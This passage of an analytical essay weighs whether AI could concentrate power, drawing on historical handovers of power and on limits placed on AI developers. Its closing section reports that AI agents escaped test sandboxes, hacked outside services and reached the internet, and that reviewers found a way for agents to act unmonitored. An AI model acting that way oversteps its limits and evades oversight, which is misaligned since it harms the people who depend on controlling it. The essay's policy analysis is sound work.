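These examples show that people have protections besides being needed, but not that those protections would survive if people were no longer needed. Pensioners' votes count only because officials and soldiers respect election results, and Norway still needs its workers.

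#### Can AI do the work?

In one survey, researchers who had published in leading AI journals gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They also gave an even chance that machines would fully automate every occupation by 2116. The two questions are very similar, so the gap of nearly 70 years suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

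The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that there is still no job from 2022 that AI can do from start to finish. Thompson adds that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose work once looked easy to automate.

A ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone, though. If AI cut the number of soldiers a government needed from 100,000 to 1,000, the ruler could choose those 1,000 for their loyalty and pay them very well. But each of them would be harder to replace, so together they might threaten the ruler, as ruling allies do in Svolik's account.

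Very small groups have sometimes seized power without AI, as ten soldiers did in Ghana in 1981. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, but the new rulers then need many more people to govern the country. AI might therefore be more useful for keeping power than for seizing it. So far, there is little evidence that AI could replace whole armies. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would by 2030 field a lethal weapon that works without human involvement, and even such a weapon would fall far short of replacing an army's soldiers.

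#### Would AI obey?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic trains Claude to have. It says that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, describes conscientious objection as the most striking part of Anthropic's document, because people normally reserve it for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. A more critical article in Lawfare argues that a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and that Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this.

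Anthropic wrote the document and trains the model, so it could change both. The clause might stop an executive who tried to misuse the current version of Claude, but it is much weaker protection against a company that decides to retrain Claude. A powerful customer could also demand a version without the clause, as the Department of War did when it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

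People may hesitate to seize power with AI systems that might act against them, so unreliable AI offers some accidental protection. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that it acts against everyone's wishes, but also makes it more useful to anyone who wants to seize power.

### Heads of state or company leaders?

Forethought thinks the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. A July 2026 essay on executive power, which concentrates on the American president and China's general secretary, argues that heads of state are much better placed to take control than companies are, because they already command the army and police, and officials usually obey them in an emergency. A company would have to build its own force, and even if it did so secretly or gradually, the government would probably notice and intervene. Anyone else who wanted power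 would find it easier to win over a head of state than to compete with one.

One objection is that stable democracies don't have coups. The essay replies that elected leaders who seize power now usually do so through steps that look roughly legal, so counting coups misses most of the danger. This is a good reply. The essay also argues that the record of stable democracies avoiding coups is thin, since Chile was a stable democracy until 1973 and neighbouring countries in the same period aren't independent tests. A thin record makes the risk uncertain, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

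The essay's third reply is that courts and elections take months or years, so a president who expects AI to transform the country before the next election has less reason to worry about being voted out. This argument depends on AI advancing very quickly and would matter much less if the change took decades.

The Department of War managed to replace most of its use of Claude, which supports the essay's view of companies. Company leaders also depend on their staff, as Altman's return and Brockman's cancelled donation showed. An executive who automated most of the company's research would have much less to fear from employees, and fewer people could notice and report wrongdoing. The executive would also be an easier target, because one person is easier to bribe or threaten than a whole team.

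Forethought includes company leaders among the people who could gain control, largely because governments may come to depend on AI systems those companies built, without being able to tell whose interests the systems serve. A company could then gain control through the state, without building a rival force.

The essay agrees that companies would do better to work through the state, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Neither account settles who would be in charge afterwards, which depends on whether the state could manage without the company. The American government can currently choose among several developers, but it would have much less choice if one developer had a long lead or if the government had merged them all into a single project.

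Whoever ended up in charge of one country might still face a rival country with similar AI, but the rival's citizens might have no more say than those of the first country.

### Would competition keep power spread out?

Power may stay distributed because many people will have AI. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* compares AI to guns. Inventing a gun doesn't make someone very powerful if others can have guns too. The ability needed to take over the world rises as everyone else's technology improves.

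The comparison works better for the quality of AI than for its quantity. One person can fire only one or two guns, but a company with enough chips can run a million copies of the same model. A rival that could run only a thousand copies would have equally good AI but a thousandth of the workforce. Open models have stayed close behind the best closed ones, but computing capacity is much more concentrated. Wide access to good models therefore doesn't guarantee even roughly equal power. Access could also narrow if developers decide their best models are too dangerous or too valuable to sell.

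80,000 Hours gives other reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may not become much more persuasive than people, and it may not speed up AI research enough to give anyone a large lead. Nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose out if a tiny group took control, so voters, journalists, officials and rival companies all have reason to resist.

This is the best reason for optimism, but it assumes that people can see what is happening and act together, which is harder when power grows in small steps.

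### Would slow adoption give institutions time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will change society fast enough to overwhelm its institutions. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two argue that many steps lie between a more capable model and its effects on society. A hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs, for example, has to test it, train staff, and satisfy regulators and insurers. People can intervene at each step, even if AI has learned to improve itself.

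Both sides can cite figures on AI adoption. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, reports in its *AI Index Report 2026* that generative AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and that 88% of the organisations in its survey data used AI in 2025. But it also reports that the use of agents is still at an early stage. Agents matter more to whether influence lasts, because an organisation that has replaced its payroll department with them can't stop using them tomorrow, as it could with a chatbot that its staff consult.

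Slow adoption wouldn't by itself prevent power from concentrating. The East India Company traded for more than 150 years before it governed Bengal, and Athens disarmed its allies over decades. The extra time helps only if people use it to prevent this. Some institutions may also adopt AI faster than others. For example, an army that fears its rival is automating has less patience for testing than a hospital does.

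Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Narayanan and Kapoor find concentrated power, inequality and the erosion of democracy far more plausible than a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. They object to keeping advanced AI in a few hands for safety's sake, because that would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those few failed. They would rather spread the technology and make society better at withstanding harm. Their disagreement with 80,000 Hours is therefore mostly about how fast AI will change things and what to do about it.

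### Would a loss of influence be bad?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, challenges a different part of the argument. In a 2024 addition to his thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), he argued that AI systems whose goals differ from ours will probably work within existing institutions. They might seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, which could benefit both sides. He opposes AI systems taking power by force, but thinks a peaceful and lawful transfer of power to them would probably be good, or at least neutral. He also thinks AI systems may be conscious, in which case their interests would count too.

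On this view, people could live as pensioners do now, on investments, government payments and help from their families. A similar argument is that European aristocrats lost most of their power during the Industrial Revolution while society as a whole got richer, often including the aristocrats.

People can get richer while losing power. Suppose ordinary people own half the world's wealth and earn 3% a year on it, while AI systems or their owners earn 8% on the other half. After 50 years, ordinary people would be more than four times as rich but would own only about 9% of the total. Whether this is a good outcome depends on whether the majority owners keep respecting the minority's property. Pensioners can rely on the law today partly because working people expect to grow old and need the same protection, but AI systems wouldn't have that reason to uphold the law.

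Barnett has more faith in society's response. He expects governments to regulate AI too much, because he can barely think of a technology they regulate too little. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that they regulate synthetic biology and AI itself too little. Even if Barnett is right about AI systems, his argument does little to justify a few people ruling through obedient machines, because the aristocrats lost power to a much larger group and here the larger group would be the one losing it.

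Concentrating power might reduce other dangers. A developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, great powers couldn't go to war with each other, and fewer people would have AI that could help make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously but isn't sure that they outweigh the harm. Governments could reduce the same dangers through regulation and international agreements. The benefits would also arrive only after somebody had won, and until then the prospect of permanent control would give every competitor a stronger reason to take risks.

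A ruler who couldn't be removed might treat people well, since AI could produce enough for everyone and the ruler would have less reason to jail critics. But people would have no way to make that ruler keep a promise. Warning about this kind of power is also risky, because it could give ambitious people the idea of seizing it, or persuade them to do so before somebody else does.

### A simulation that predicts autocracy

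In 2026 a contributor submitted a simulation to an online forum and estimated a 55–65% chance of "stable autocracy" within 20 years. The forum automatically rejected the post, so few outsiders have probably checked it, but the simulation is a useful example of how such predictions work.

In the simulation, AI companies gain power as they pull ahead and replace workers. The public notices the unemployment after about a year and a half, and new laws follow two and a half years after that. Meanwhile, the companies use their growing power to weaken the laws:

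net resistance = strength of the laws × (1 − capture),

where *capture* is the fraction of the laws' effect that lobbying removes. If the laws have a strength of 0.8 and capture is 0.9, net resistance is only 0.08. If capture stops at 0.5, net resistance is 0.4, which is five times as high. In every scenario, the contributor found that resistance was below 8% by the time the companies held 60% of all power.

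The pessimistic result therefore depends heavily on how much capture grows. The contributor based that growth on lobbying budgets, such as OpenAI's, which rose sevenfold between 2023 and 2024. But budgets don't measure how much influence the spending buys. AI companies and their backers spent far more on the 2026 elections and had mixed results.

The simulation also assumes that leads widen. The contributor infers this from measurements by METR in which AI's abilities doubled about every seven months. But a leader pulls away only if it improves faster than its rivals, and these measurements don't show that.

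The simulation's results also depend on treating the leading companies as roughly one bloc, although they compete and some are in rival countries. Changing the forecast of how quickly AI replaces workers moves the date when the companies reach 60% from 2031 to 2041. The contributor nevertheless concludes that the chance to intervene closes in about 2027, while admitting that the dates could be off by three to five years.

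"Stable autocracy" is also a misleading name for the outcome. The contributor defines it as up to ten entities controlling more than 60% of the world's economic power in a way that democratic methods can't reverse. Ten fiercely competing companies or countries could meet this definition without forming a single autocracy.

Finally, the 55–65% estimate for stable autocracy is the contributor's own judgement, not a result of the equations. The post also gives 15% to competing autocracies, 10% to a sudden public awakening, 10% to shortages of energy or chips that slow AI down, and 15% to successful early reform. If these outcomes don't overlap, they total 50%, which leaves at most 50% for stable autocracy.

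## What makes leaders give power back?

In that simulation the leading companies never give up any power, but real governments and companies sometimes do. The United States gave up its oversight of internet addresses in 2016, and in the 1970s it accepted a smaller role in the organisation that ran the main international network of communications satellites. Both arrangements began as temporary and outlasted their first deadline.

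### Internet addresses

Web addresses work because computers share a master list of endings such as .com and .uk. In 1998 a new Californian nonprofit, ICANN, began to manage this list under agreements with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve each change. The department planned to withdraw by September 2000.

Instead, the US government kept extending the arrangement. Other governments disliked one country having the final say, but the system worked, and in 2005 the Bush administration said the United States would keep its role. Pressure grew in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. The heads of ICANN and several technical bodies then called for a faster end to American oversight, and some governments wanted a United Nations agency to take over.

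In March 2014 the department announced that it would leave if ICANN and the people who relied on it could agree on an acceptable plan. It ruled out any plan that put governments in charge. The work took two years, so the department extended its contract to 30 September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz campaigned against the handover, and four states sued to stop it. A judge denied their request on the last day, and the contract expired at midnight.

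By then, the government's role would end when the contract ran out unless the government acted to keep it. Few users had reason to fear the change, because ICANN had managed the list for 18 years and would continue to do so. But this power was also easy to give up, since the department had mostly checked that ICANN followed its own procedures. The case is therefore weak evidence about leaders with more to lose.

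### Intelsat

In 1964 a group of countries signed an interim agreement to build a satellite network for telephone calls and television. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had created two years earlier, managed the network and held about 61% of the votes. The agreement allowed new members to dilute this share, but not below half. The other countries accepted these terms because the United States had most of the technology.

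The interim agreements also set a timetable for their own replacement. The consortium, later called Intelsat, had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, with the aim of bringing them into force a year later. The negotiations overran, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. From then on, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. Votes also depended on how much each country used the network, and the American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s. Comsat stayed on as manager under a six-year contract, after which Intelsat's own staff took over.

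The United States had good reasons to agree to this. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so an American network without foreign partners could not have connected calls to other countries. European governments were also starting to build their own satellites. Comsat could accept a smaller role because it remained the largest shareholder and had six years to hand over the work.

### The emergency over Iran

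In November 1979, after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter declared a national emergency and froze the Iranian government's assets. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since it began.

On paper, this emergency has a stricter time limit than Intelsat's interim agreement had. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. For decades, presidents have continued the Iran emergency with nearly the same notice, on the grounds that relations are not back to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages. These reasons have some basis, since the two countries remain enemies, but the president who holds the emergency powers also decides whether the reasons are good enough.

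Congress can vote to end an emergency, but if the president vetoes the resolution, it needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. In 2019 it voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border and failed to override his veto. It ended the Covid emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

### How often presidents overstay

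Presidents who reach a term limit sometimes try to stay in office. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) identified 234 occasions between 2000 and 2018, across 106 countries, when a president was due to reach a term limit. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit. By their count, about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried, or about half excluding the strongest democracies.

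None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. The table shows the main method each of them used.

| Method | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Get the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |
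| All methods | 60 | 67% |

The paper elsewhere gives a success rate of two-thirds for delaying elections, but three attempts are too few to tell us much either way.

Altogether 40 attempts succeeded, so presidents evaded about 17% of the limits that fell due. Limits also deter some presidents from trying. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay in office but didn't try because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues don't count his case as an attempt, so the two-thirds success rate makes term limits look weaker than they are.

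The only court that stopped a president was Colombia's constitutional court, which blocked Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term in 2010. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts. Most failed attempts met widespread popular resistance, and protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to parliament. Amending a constitution is very public, which gives opponents something to organise against. Quieter methods mostly succeeded more often, although a president who controls the courts is probably stronger to begin with.

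The exception is installing a successor, because the successor then has the powers of the office. Vladimir Putin stayed in control while Dmitry Medvedev was Russia's president, but four of the six leaders who tried to keep control this way failed.

Leaders of established democracies are more likely to give power back. In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011) found that these leaders observe term limits remarkably often, and they think the clarity of the limits helps. It is easy to tell whether a president has served two terms, but people can argue for years about whether he has abused his office.

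The type of term limit may matter too. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be autocrats are more likely to leave if they may run again after a break. The chance to return makes leaving less frightening, and rivals can use the break to build strength. But this kind of limit also suits a leader like Putin, who had a loyal successor to hold the office for him.

### Four conditions

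These cases suggest that leaders are more likely to give power back when:

- the arrangement ends on a fixed date, or at some other point that everyone can recognise;
- somebody else is ready to do the job;
- people the leader doesn't control can enforce the limit;
- the leader can step back without losing too much.

A deadline for giving up power did little without the other conditions. The Commerce Department completed the internet handover 16 years after its first deadline, and the Iran emergency gets a new end date every November. The early Roman dictators had a six-month limit, colleagues who could take over, soldiers who wouldn't help them stay, and a safe retirement. The internet handover had a successor and a safe exit, but other governments could only push for it, not force it. These cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, or whether one can make up for the lack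 of another.

### Limits on AI developers

We can check several existing limits on AI developers against these conditions. The limits differ most in who can enforce them and whether a developer can get out of them.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Can the developer withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, through the directors they choose | Yes, if enough shareholders agree |
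| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, but evaluators can publish findings | Yes, with some embarrassment |
| White House accord | Nobody | Yes |
| Illinois's audit law | The state's attorney general | Not while the law stands |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Only by leaving the EU market |
| EU rules on moving personal data | Data protection authorities and courts | Only by leaving the EU market |

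#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced this trust in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, a share due to rise to a majority of the board. They could then replace the people who hire and fire the chief executive. Under the terms Anthropic described, however, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said it wanted a way to correct mistakes in an experimental design. The trust also depends on people obeying the board, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff and investors defeated its board even though the board had full legal authority.

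#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR staff can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has less access and needs approval to publish.

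OpenAI's version is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

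In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

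In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. The terms he quotes support that claim. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may at least disclose the refusal.

Evaluators can embarrass a developer, which gives them influence over it but not power. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in real decisions. Embedded evaluations could still help someone else enforce a limit. Most failed attempts to evade term limits failed because the public could see what the president was doing, whereas outsiders can currently see little of what happens inside an AI developer.

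The developers also choose their evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, although METR's right to publish without approval reduces the problem.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' pledges include working with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

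The accord has still had some effect. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its evaluators as supporting its commitments under the accord. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. The accord's vaguer promise could make that specific pledge easier to forget.

#### Illinois and the European Union

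Illinois's audit law makes part of this voluntary practice mandatory by requiring large AI developers to have outside auditors check their safety practices. A developer that changes its mind can't cancel the requirement, though it can lobby the state to amend the law or Congress to override it. Auditors can also become too lenient. Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts for years while earning large fees from the company, and an AI developer that picks and pays its own auditor could create the same problem.

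The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the European market.

A developer can avoid these rules by not selling in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation. Leaving altogether would mean giving up a market of about 450 million people, so a threat to leave is expensive to carry out. But if Europeans came to depend on one developer's agents, they would lose more if it left, and the Commission might hesitate to impose a large fine. The power is also new, so nobody yet knows how firmly the Commission will use it.

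#### The right to leave

Rules that make it easier to switch AI providers help to get a successor ready. EU law already lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company, in a form that another company's software can read. Authorities generally interpret this right as covering what a person provided or did, but not what the company inferred from it. A user could probably take her messages to a new AI agent, but perhaps not the old agent's model of her preferences, which may have taken longest to build.

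Von Thun's proposed compatibility rule would go further. Once it worked, users could leave a developer without waiting for an official to decide that it had become too powerful. A regulator would still have to keep the rule working, since a company could comply by offering a slow or clumsy export tool. Von Thun also proposes to stop companies from favouring their own agents on platforms they control, and to give agents a legal duty to act in their users' interests.

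### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026 before any court or regulator required it to. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes one pause to this incident and to early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might be dangerously good at hacking.

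| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Yes, by 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks | Yes, on 28 August |
| Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Not when news of it broke on 28 September |

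Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and its customer products during the August pause. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

The September pause was broader but shorter. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as admitting that the agents managed to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet." OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had found and resumed training.

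OpenAI made these decisions itself and also decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume training. It published an account of the repairs, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, more than three weeks after training resumed. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

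The pauses probably did little to weaken OpenAI's position. Even if the two-week and 11-day pauses had delayed its models by the full 25 days, the delay would equal about one point on Epoch AI's index at the recent pace of progress, which is less than the margin of error in a model's score. However, OpenAI said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

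Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI's frontier models no longer have internet access while they train. This restriction has lasted longer than the pauses. It may limit what OpenAI can teach the models, but OpenAI can restore access whenever it decides its safeguards justify it.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was potentially a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a new model's potential sales. OpenAI shelved the model after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, but could still use it for its own research.

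These decisions are still evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop. OpenAI paused while Anthropic was level with it or slightly ahead. But it did so after a public scandal, and each training pause gave rivals little time to take advantage. A year-long pause would be a much harder test.

OpenAI may not be able to decide alone next time. In November, California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". If the state wins and a court orders OpenAI to limit how it trains its models, the company will need the court's permission to lift those limits.
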